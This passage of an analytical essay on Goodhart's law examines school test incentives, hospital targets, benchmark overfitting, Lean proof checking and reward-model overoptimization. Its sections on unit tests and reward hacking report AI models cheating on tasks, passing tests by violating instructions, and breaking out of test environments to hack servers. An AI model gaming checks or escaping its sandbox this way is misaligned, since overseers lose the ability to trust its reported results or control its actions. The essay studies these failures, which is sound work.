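### Whether pupils learned more

Comparing scores on two tests can reveal inflation, but not how much pupils would have learned without the incentives. The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) therefore excluded the Texas study and others without a suitable comparison group. It reviewed 15 incentive programmes, using low-stakes tests where possible. The reviewers selected studies by their design, not their results, so the review includes successes as well as failures.

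To assess incentives aimed at schools in the 1990s, the council used a meta-analysis that compared states with and without them, mostly on NAEP scores. Of 76 estimated effects, 66 were positive, 2 were zero and 8 were negative. The average was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. This is the closest thing to a count of successes and failures for a real target, but the estimates do not represent 76 separate programmes, because most of the studies analysed the same national data in different ways.

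In 2001 a federal law, No Child Left Behind, extended such incentives to every state. Dee and Jacob estimated that by 2007 it had raised grade 4 mathematics scores on NAEP by 0.23 standard deviations. The average effect across reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 was again 0.08. They found no significant change in science scores, although these had no consequences under the law and schools might therefore have neglected the subject.

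Individual programmes varied more:

- **Chicago** introduced penalties for schools in 1996 and made pupils who failed attend summer school or repeat the year. Four years later, scores on the test that counted were 0.2 standard deviations above the expected trend in reading and 0.3 in mathematics. Jacob's estimates for a second test, without consequences, averaged only 0.04. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.2 on it, but pupils in grades 3 and 6 gained little or did worse.
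- **Kenya** had two experiments with very different results. Rewards for teachers raised scores on the district exams by 0.14 in the second year, but the average effect on a separate test was 0.01. Prizes for girls and their parents worked much better. In the district where the programme ran smoothly, the girls were still 0.19 ahead on a separate test a year later.
- **The Teacher Advancement Program**, which combines bonuses with training, had opposite effects on younger and older pupils in two American states. On a test that did not affect the bonuses, pupils in grades 2 to 5 made more progress than pupils at other schools, while pupils in grades 9 and 10 made less.

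The clearest harm came from exams that pupils must pass to finish high school. The exams were supposed to make pupils learn more, but the National Research Council found that their average effect on achievement was zero. Its preferred estimate is that the more difficult exams lowered the graduation rate by 2.1 percentage points. Ho and Polikoff reach a similar conclusion and add that the losses fell mainly on Black pupils and those with very low scores. A harder standard will stop some people from graduating, and some of them obtained an equivalent certificate instead.

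The council judged the benefits of test-based incentives to be small overall. Ho and Polikoff are more positive and conclude that holding schools accountable often raises average achievement. They point to newer studies with better methods and don't regard an effect of 0.2 as small. But the newer results are mixed. Several studies comparing schools just above and just below the threshold for a penalty found gains in North Carolina, Wisconsin and Kentucky, essentially no effect in Louisiana and Michigan, and no effect or a loss in New York State. A later national push to evaluate teachers partly by test scores had no effect on achievement.

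All of these studies use one test to check another. The National Research Council notes that if teachers concentrate on whatever is easy to test, scores on the second test can be misleading too. Pupils' outcomes as adults are a better check, and Ho and Polikoff describe one study that tracked them. Texas schools in danger of a "low performing" label in the 1990s raised their scores, and their pupils were later more likely to finish college and earned more at age 25. At higher-performing schools, the effect was negative. The researchers attributed this to schools moving weak pupils into categories, such as special education, that were exempt from the test.

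This pattern roughly fits the prediction from Wentworth's nail factory, that targets help badly run organisations and harm well-run ones. Ho and Polikoff also report that accountability tends to help the lowest-performing schools most. But the harm in Texas came from a way to avoid the test, not from a school running out of improvements that required no trade-offs, as happens in the factory.

One study used unusual patterns in answers to estimate that about 5 percent of Chicago teachers had probably cheated on the state exams. That is far too many to ignore, but a measure can still be useful if most of the other teachers respond by teaching better.

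### Hospital queues and job training

In the early 2000s, the English government set maximum waiting times for hospitals, published ratings of their performance and put managers who missed the targets at risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence that hospitals gamed the targets. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit. At one hospital, staff met a target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. About 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

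Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, assessed the targets' overall effect by comparing England with other parts of the United Kingdom, which had not adopted the same regime. The targets reduced waiting times in England, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had neglected less closely monitored care or sent patients home in worse health. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour limit in emergency departments and found large improvements and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted.

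These findings are compatible. Harm to 25 eye patients is serious, but it would hardly show up in averages for a whole country. Someone who read only Bevan and Hood, though, could easily conclude that the targets had failed.

The waiting-time target also had an advantage over a school test, because shorter waits are part of what patients want. A hospital that really shortens its waits has achieved something, whereas a higher test score is worth little unless the pupil has learned more.

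American job-training agencies were judged by a proxy that was easier to manipulate. Under a federal programme that began in the 1980s, their bonuses depended partly on how many trainees had jobs when they left, and the agencies had some freedom to choose the date on which a trainee officially left. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies chose these dates to increase their bonuses, and that this gaming made the training less effective. This is evidence that the gaming harmed the training as well as distorting the records. But it doesn't establish that trainees would have been better off without the bonuses, because the bonuses may also have led agencies to improve their training in other ways.

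### The rungs these cases reached

The table places each case on the ladder, judged by the best available evidence about the goal.

| Case | What happened to the goal | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Random decision problems | Fell from its peak in 19.3 percent of results | 4 in those results |
| Texas state test | Rose much less than the scores | 1, and possibly 2 for comparing schools |
| Incentives for schools across the United States | Rose slightly on average | 1 |
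| Chicago schools | Rose in grade 8, with little gain or a loss in grades 3 and 6 | 1 in grade 8, 3 or 5 in the others |
| Teacher rewards in Kenya | Did not measurably change | 3 |
| High school exit exams | No gain in learning, and fewer graduates | 5 |
| English waiting times | Improved overall, but some eye patients came to harm | No higher than 1 overall, 5 for those patients |
| Job-training bonuses | Gaming did some damage, but the net effect is unknown | At least 1 |

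Inflated scores were common in the school programmes. Fairly often there was no real gain, but a net loss was unusual. None of the cases came close to rung 6. The evidence does not support a more precise estimate than "unusual", because governments did not choose these programmes at random and the studies overlap.

These frequencies also apply only to the pressure that the programmes exerted, which was sometimes slight and which nobody has measured on a common scale. In an Indian experiment, bonuses averaging about 3 percent of teachers' pay raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, and also raised scores in subjects that earned no bonus. A defender of the law can reasonably reply that much stronger pressure would have done more damage. Testing this would require proxies that people or machines have optimized about as hard as they can.

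## Proxies that held up under strong optimization

People have optimized some machine learning proxies much harder than any school test. Thousands of researchers may compete for years to raise one score, or a company may use a great deal of computing power to raise it. Some of these proxies failed, like the reward models in the gold-model experiments. Others kept tracking the goal, and the reason they did so bears on whether Goodhart's law is a theorem, an empirical regularity or folk wisdom.

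### Test sets that researchers reused for years

Researchers measure an image classifier by the share of images it labels correctly in a fixed test set. This score is a proxy for its accuracy on new images of the same kind. Researchers worked intensively on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. They repeatedly changed their models after seeing the scores, so the best scores might have come to depend on quirks of those particular test images.

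In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), following the original procedures as closely as they could. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of an older model and the top-scoring model on each.

| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 |
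| CIFAR-10, top-scoring model | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet, top-scoring model | 82.9 | 72.2 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed and the gains carried over to the new images, which makes this less clear a case of Goodhart's law than it looks. The top ImageNet model beat AlexNet by 26 points on the original images and by 28 on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting quirks of the old images, the later models would have gained much less on the new ones.

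Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. Both they and the creators of ImageNet had paid workers to pick out the photos that showed a given object. Accuracy fell by 12 points on average with new photos that workers had picked about as often as the original ones, but rose 2 points above its original level with the new photos they had picked most often. All the photos had correct labels, so a small difference in how people chose them could account for the whole drop.

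Recht and colleagues also conclude that later models are more robust because they lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but this depends on the scale. The top CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while the older model's did not quite double. Recht and colleagues report that a different scale, which treats image difficulty as normally distributed, fits their data better. On that scale, the two CIFAR-10 models lost the same amount, about 0.45 standard deviations, and the top ImageNet model lost slightly more than AlexNet (0.36 versus 0.32). The safer conclusion is that a decade of reuse did little or no damage to the rankings.

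### Contestants on Kaggle

The new images were not a random sample from the original source, so Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. The competition website Kaggle mostly avoids this problem by dividing each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but Kaggle picks the winners by their scores on the private part, and nobody sees those scores until the end.

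Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was less than 2 points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Of the five with larger gaps, one had not split its data properly and the others had very little test data. One of those four had 90 public test examples, and in another all the data came from seven people.

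The top 10 percent of submissions had the most opportunity to adapt to the public part. In the four largest competitions, their public and private scores differed by at most about 1 point, and in one the private scores were higher. The gaps were often larger than chance would produce, so a little overfitting may have occurred. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the absence of a serious problem a deep surprise.

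Simple statistics make it less surprising. As *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains, the luck in a model's score shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, N, if nobody used those examples to design the model. The standard deviation due to luck is at most 0.5/√N. The largest competition had about 249,000 public examples, so its standard deviation was at most about 0.1 percentage points. If its 35,247 submissions had all been equally good and differed only in luck, the luckiest would have been overrated by less than half a percentage point.

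A contestant who deliberately exploited the public score could do far better. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and she submits 1,000 sets of random answers. She flips every answer in the sets that score below 50 percent, then takes a majority vote of all the sets. The vote will score about 60 percent on the test, although it is no better than chance on new questions. Her best single set would score only about 51.6 percent.

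Ordinary analysis can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used held-out data to find which variables were related to the answer, then evaluated the result on the same data, which inflated the score. Limiting what the analyst could learn from the held-out data prevented this.

Kaggle contestants had little reason to exploit the public score, because the private score decided who won. ImageNet researchers did have a reason, because their papers reported scores on the reused test set. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers may have unintentionally protected themselves from overfitting by using the test set in a restricted way, or that the models they tried were too similar to overfit much.

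*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) examines the second idea. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, luck affects their comparison only through the few images on which they disagree. On 10,000 images, the difference in measured accuracy between two models that are each 80 percent accurate has a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points if their mistakes are independent, but only 0.2 points if they disagree on 4 percent of the images.

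A proxy of the same general kind as the Kaggle score is less reliable in automatic tuning, where a program chooses a model's settings by their score on validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many such runs and found no overtuning in about 60 percent of them. In the rest, the program ended with settings that did worse on new data than some it had earlier ranked first, which is rung 4 of the ladder. In about 10 percent of cases, the final settings were worse than the default or the first ones tried, which is rung 5. The harm was usually mild.

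### Pretraining loss and later ability

Before developers train a language model to be useful, they train it to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its pretraining loss is the average of -log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If P is the true distribution of the text and Q is the model's, then on fresh text

expected loss = entropy of P + KL divergence of Q from P.

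The text's entropy does not depend on the model, so a model can lower its expected loss on fresh text only by predicting better. When the goal is prediction, the loss is therefore almost identical to the goal.

Developers usually want abilities such as arithmetic or programming, though, and the loss is a looser proxy for those because a large gain in one ability can barely lower it. Suppose answers to arithmetic problems make up one token in 100,000. If a model raises the probability it gives to the right answers from 10 to 90 percent, its average loss falls by only (ln 9)/100,000, or about 0.00002 nats.

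*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from smaller models, and found a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Lower loss can also come with worse results. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small model, pretrained on 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. After both were given the same training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks.

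This is a small rung 4 effect. Over a much wider range, developers have made models far more capable by reducing the loss. The loss therefore held up well as a guide to general progress, but it does not reliably predict particular abilities.

### Proof checkers

Formal proof checking is the strongest current example of a proxy that holds up under optimization. In Lean, the most widely used proof checker in recent AI work, a mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. A developer can reward a model for each proof that the kernel accepts, or let the model search until one passes.

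In 2026 this produced major theorems. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on November 23 OpenAI and Anthropic released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. The result implies that nobody can calculate a matrix's permanent efficiently, although the very similar determinant is easy to calculate. Both proofs came with Lean versions, and Anthropic's also passed three independently written checkers. Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read.

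Experts have begun to rely on the Lean proof checker. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos que afectarían* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now assumes a proof from these AI companies is correct unless he hears otherwise, because they back their results with Lean. In Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher likewise presumed that an OpenAI model's solution to his own open problem was correct before he had digested the proof.

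Mathematicians are much more wary of AI proofs written in ordinary prose. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that such proofs always look convincing, and that AI systems with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to achieve it. This kind of cheating can work when a proof only has to persuade a reader. Persuasive writing has no effect on the Lean kernel's check, so the reliability of the Lean results does not depend on the model's honesty.

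### False proofs that passed

The kernel is a computer program, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it although it was invalid. According to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick behind it to a short proof of a contradiction three days later and reported it, and the developers released a correction within an hour.

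A second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But according to the release notes in Lean (2026), Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. Independent checkers therefore help less against someone who searches for weaknesses in all of them. Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that appeared as checked because of an error in how Lean handled pieces of text.

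Such bugs matter more when the theorem is harder to prove. Let p be the chance that an attempt is a real proof, and q the chance that it exploits a bug. The share of accepted attempts that are real proofs is p/(p + q). If p is one in a thousand and q is one in a billion, only about one accepted proof in a million is false. If the theorem is so hard that p is one in a trillion, false proofs outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. If the statement is false, p is zero, and every accepted proof exploits a bug. A checker therefore has to be more reliable for harder problems, even if the optimizer stays the same.

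But with a proof checker, unlike most other proxies, anyone can recheck old results after the developers fix a bug. Only the proofs that relied on the bug will fail.

### What the formal statement leaves out

A larger gap remains between the formal statement and what people meant by it. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 - 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean. Someone might also write assumptions that nothing can satisfy, and any conclusion follows from those. A model that searches hard for a proof is likely to find such a loophole, because exploiting it is often much easier than proving the intended theorem.

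A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) calls a wrongly coded problem a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the VP ≠ VNP proof. In its documentation for that proof, Anthropic similarly says that Lean checks that the proof establishes the encoded statements but cannot check that they capture everything the paper claims.

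The startup Physical Superintelligence left the same task to human readers when it used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), one of the theorems also relies on an earlier result that nobody had translated into Lean.

The Lean code and the written paper did not match in OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared the two and found different arguments. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The error in this case was in the written explanation, which the kernel does not check.

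People still have much less to check than they would without Lean. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines once the standard definitions are in place. A mathematician can read those lines carefully and have the kernel check the other 17 million.

Lean is an excellent proxy for whether a formal statement is true, but a poor one for the health of mathematics. In an October lecture described in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to wider ends, and that blindly optimizing for it was now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". A kernel cannot measure whether anyone understands a proof or whether young researchers still have problems to learn from.

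### Unit tests and other checks that failed

Programmers check software with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Like proof checkers, these tests give a clear pass or fail result without a human judge, and developers use both as rewards in reinforcement learning. But a test covers only a few of the possible inputs. If a test checks whether a program can sort the list 3, 1, 2, the program can pass by always returning 1, 2, 3. An agent that can edit the project's files may also be able to rewrite the test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* classes this as an attack on the environment, because the agent changes what people use to observe its work.

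How often models cheat varies greatly between settings. In June 2025 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of its attempts at a larger set, mostly software tasks. The model could see the entire scoring function in the first set.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed unit tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one set of these tasks, which shows that it often violated the instructions when that was the only way to pass. The figure does not estimate how often it cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Both measurements are of 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to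 the rates for current models.

More recent agents have gone further. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (August 2026), Aaronson noted that several AI systems had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers. As far as he knew, they had done so only to cheat on the benchmarks they had been given.

Faulty tests and leaked answers can also make a score unreliable, even when the agent does nothing wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers used for years to compare models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit of it that OpenAI published in February 2026. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They chose problems that looked suspicious, so this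 rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16 percent of the 500 problems had such flaws. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the published solutions from memory.

Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a successor benchmark, when it was released, whereas comparable models scored over 70 percent on the original. Landgrebe and Smith present this as an instance of Goodhart's law, but concede that the new problems are longer and harder. As with ImageNet, the size of the drop alone is weak evidence of Goodhart's law. It would be better to test whether models that improved on the old benchmark also improved on the new one.

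Kutasov and colleagues made a comparison of that kind for AI behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The first kind of training made little or no progress towards the goal, as on rung 3, and a developer who saw only the test score would have missed this.

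### Which explanations survive

These cases suggest several possible reasons why a proxy holds up. The table shows how far three of them apply.

| Proxy | Is it the same as the goal? | Can the optimizer exploit the check? | Is there a fresh check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | Nearly | Yes, but researchers mostly did not | Only in 2019 | Rankings held |
| Kaggle public score | Nearly | Yes, but with little to gain | Yes, the private score | Held, except with little or badly split data |
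| Pretraining loss | For prediction, but not for particular abilities | Hardly, on fresh text | Yes | Held for prediction, less well for abilities |
| Lean | For formal statements | Only through bugs | Yes, other and later checkers | Held, apart from deliberate exploits |
| Unit tests | No | Often | Sometimes | Often failed |
| Misbehaviour test | No | Not directly | Yes, separate audits | Failed after training on similar cases |

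A proxy that is the same as the goal cannot diverge from it. This explains most of Lean's success and part of English hospitals' success with waiting times. But the explanation is nearly a tautology, and it does not apply to the test sets, where the score always included some luck.

Preventing the optimizer from influencing the check clearly helps with unit tests, but it isn't enough on its own. The language models in the gold-model experiments couldn't change the reward model that scored them, and they still overoptimized it.

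Fresh data mostly reveals failures rather than preventing them. Kutasov and colleagues learned from separate audits that one kind of training had not worked, but the audits did not improve the model. Fresh data can prevent harm if someone uses it to correct the proxy or to decide when to stop optimizing, as in the experiments that retrained a reward model over several rounds.

A limit on the proxy's error explains the most. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε for any option that the optimizer can reach. Let x be the option with the highest proxy score, and let b be the option that is best by the goal. Then

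G(x) ≥ M(x) - ε ≥ M(b) - ε ≥ G(b) - 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because x has the highest proxy score. Full optimization of the proxy therefore ends at most 2ε below the best possible result. If test scores are always within 1 percentage point of true accuracy, the model with the highest test score is at most 2 points less accurate than the best available model. This theorem guarantees that optimizing the proxy is safe, unlike the theorems in the earlier sections, which predicted failure.

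The limit on the error has to hold for every option the optimizer can reach, so a low average error isn't enough. A reward model can be accurate on almost every answer and still greatly overrate a few, which the optimizer then finds. Unit tests have the same weakness, since a useless program can pass all of them. For a test set, the limit depends on which models people try. The error was small for the models that contestants submitted to Kaggle, but the contestant who combined 1,000 random guesses would have raised it to 10 points.

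### Was the pressure too low?

Low optimization pressure alone probably does not explain why the Kaggle proxy held up while some of Gao and colleagues' proxies failed. By the measure from the first section, choosing the best of 35,247 random submissions would apply about 9.5 nats of pressure, nearly as much as the best-of-60,000 selection that overoptimized some of Gao and colleagues' proxies. The comparison is rough because contestants did not submit at random. They usually built on what had worked before, so they probably applied more than 9.5 nats.

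The defender's better argument is that contestants were trying to win on the private score, so they mostly looked for better models and not for ways to exploit the public score. Incentives were different on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The optimizer's curse then inflates the published score, and readers cannot correct for it because they do not know how many versions were tested.

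If this argument is right, awarding Kaggle prizes by the public score should widen the gap between public and private scores, especially in competitions with small test sets. A defender of Goodhart's law who commits to that prediction in advance is making a testable claim, rather than just insisting that the pressure must have been low.

More optimization pressure does not always make a proxy fail. An optimizer can do no more than find the option with the highest proxy score, and the inequality above already covers that option. So a proxy with a small enough limit on its error is a counterexample to any version of the law that says strong optimization spoils every imperfect measure. A defender can still hold a narrower version, in which strong optimization does harm when the proxy badly overrates some poor options and the optimizer can reach them. To apply that version to a new case, someone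 has to find out where the proxy's errors are before the optimizer reaches them. With Lean, experts can inspect a small kernel and read the statement of the theorem, but nobody has a comparable way to inspect a reward model with billions of parameters.

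## Whether the conditions for failure hold in advanced AI, and what confidence follows

If developers of advanced AI can't find a proxy's errors in advance, one could conclude that nobody knows whether the proxy will fail under strong optimization. Some researchers go further and argue that people should expect it to fail.

### The argument that failure is the default

Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David make the fullest recent case for this in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Their subject is general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can use for a wide range of tasks. The argument has five steps:

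1. A trained model never fully satisfies its training objective. Its design limits what it can represent, it learns from a finite sample of cases, and training stops before it reaches the best possible settings.
2. The objective itself leaves out part of what the developers want. Human preferences are vague and depend on context, so nobody can write them down completely as a formula. A reward model that learns from people's judgements has the same problem.
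3. The theorems about tails make the result of strong optimization depend on the distribution of the error. Since nobody can write down the goal, nobody can know this distribution.
4. To avoid strong Goodhart, the error would need a thinner tail than the goal. This is unlikely, because the error can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Strong Goodhart is therefore a "plausible default".
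5. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimization.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that the error is not zero, and a proxy with a small enough error is safe however hard one optimizes it. Maier and colleagues also suggest two of the three shortcomings in the first step as remedies. Stopping training early and restricting what the model can represent both limit optimization by making a model fall short of its objective. The third shortcoming, the finite sample, is more worrying because it changes what the model learns. For example, a model that has seen insects mostly on leaves may learn to recognize leaves instead of insects.

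The fourth step goes beyond the theorems, because the thickness of the error's tail does not determine whether optimization does harm. A heavy tail alone can't make the result worse than a random choice. Strong Goodhart requires the error to depend on the goal in a harmful way, and when it does, even normally distributed errors can do harm.

For the fifth step, not knowing the breaking point also makes it hard to choose the limit. Maier and colleagues want developers to leave a safety margin, but nobody can measure a margin from an unknown point. Among other researchers' proposals, the early-stopping rule requires a bound on the angle between goal and proxy, and the KL budget of Aouad and colleagues requires an estimate of how much of the data is relevant. Still, if harm begins only beyond some level of pressure, a lower limit is safer than a higher one, even if nobody knows that level.

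### Goodhart's Curse

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier form of the argument in *Goodhart's Curse*. He combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several estimates to be too high. If a powerful AI system learns a slightly wrong version of the values people try to give it, and searches a huge space of options for the highest score, it will tend to find options that this version overrates. This can happen even if the system isn't looking for loopholes, because many of the highest scores result from such errors.

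In a discussion of *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a commenter objects that the optimizer's curse is not this powerful, because people who optimize get less than they expect but still do better on average than people who don't. This is right if all the estimates are equally noisy, as they were for the employer who tested job applicants, but it can be wrong if the bad options have the noisiest estimates.

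Yudkowsky gives an example of this kind. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth -$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten estimates belongs to a bad action about 90 percent of the time. Picking the highest estimate therefore yields about -$17 on average, compared with -$5 for picking at random. This example reaches rung 5 of the ladder with only ten options.

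A Bayesian correction would solve the problem for anyone who knew how noisy each estimate was. Yudkowsky replies that a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the correction. He makes the same reply to the proposal that an AI system should treat its version of human values as an uncertain estimate and avoid actions it is unsure about. The system would still need a definition of what it is estimating. Suppose its designers define human values as whatever human brains want most. While the system knows little about brains, it is cautious and listens when people object. Once it learns how brains work, it concludes with certainty that they want heroin and stops treating people's objections as evidence. In this example, the safeguard works in every early test but disappears as the system becomes more capable.

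Yudkowsky concedes that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". He notes that if proxy and goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the option with the highest proxy score is the best strategy and will probably do very well. Later theorems have filled in much of what was missing. Gui and colleagues' theorem about unequal spread, for instance, covers his ten actions, but it doesn't establish whether the bad options are the noisy ones in a real system.

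### Measuring the tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and a Starling model with 7 billion. They had both models score 30,000 strings of random tokens, each 1,024 tokens long. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to how developers use a reward model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is.

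Pythia's scores for random strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for texts generated by Llama. Starling's scores for random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether the distribution was heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the reward models are consistent with light-tailed error.

Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so the researchers also searched directly for texts that Starling would overrate, using a method for attacking language models. The highest-scoring text they found was only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A model that produced this text 1 percent of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02 points while diverging from Llama by 13 nats. With the power-law errors described earlier, a model could gain 1,500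 points while diverging by 0.03 nats.

This is real evidence against the worst case, but it has several limits:

- The measurements are of the reward, which is the sum of goal and error. If the reward has a light tail, the error probably does too, but a heavy-tailed error could hide behind a goal that cancels it.
- A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about options rarer than 1 in 16,000. A threshold that strict applies 9.7 nats of pressure, which reinforcement learning can exceed.
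- The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a stronger method might find higher scores.
- Both models are small by current standards. Kwa and colleagues warn that because heavy tails are common in the real world, future sources of reward may well have them.

The measurements are also puzzling because light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal should not cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it in experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and goal are not independent. Optimizing for high error may bring out features of an answer that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. If the first explanation is right, finding light tails is not evidence that optimization is safe.

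Later work has not produced clear evidence of heavy tails in ordinary reward models. Zhang and colleagues claim that heavy tails arise in reward-model scores, citing Kwa and colleagues, whose measurements suggest the opposite. In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed, for example by adding noise.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail of the scores separately for each question put to a language model. The scores have a maximum, so a heavy tail here means that many answers score close to it. Their method selects answers more cautiously when the tail is heavy, and it did better than fixed strategies on tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences. But it measures only the tail of the scores, and a high score can come from a good answer or from a large error in the scoring.

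### Checking the top answers directly

Gui and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using questions whose answers a computer can check. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, which gives 65 combinations, and used 32 answers to each question. For each combination, they compared the eighth of answers that the reward model scored highest with all the answers. If the top eighth is correct less often, strong selection will do harm.

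This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them in programming. Selection clearly reduced accuracy in four of them. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at best-of-2 and fell 6 percentage points by best-of-32. With the other three, even best-of-2 was worse than a random choice, and accuracy had fallen 8 to 17 points by best-of-32. These failures took very little optimization pressure, since best-of-32 applies only 2.5 nats.

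One of these three reward models was Starling-7B, apparently the same model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. The two studies used different texts, so their results don't contradict each other. But a developer who had read only the first study might have trusted Starling to choose between programs, a task on which it did worse than random choice.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether a developer could have predicted the harm. They used half of the questions to decide whether to limit n and the other half to see whether the limit helped. Given one case where the limit helped and one where it didn't, the comparison of top answers ranked them correctly 98 percent of the time. A simpler measure of how well the reward model ordered answers overall was right 97 percent of the time. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers,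 was right only 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. In the six bad combinations, limiting n raised accuracy by about 9 points compared with best-of-32.

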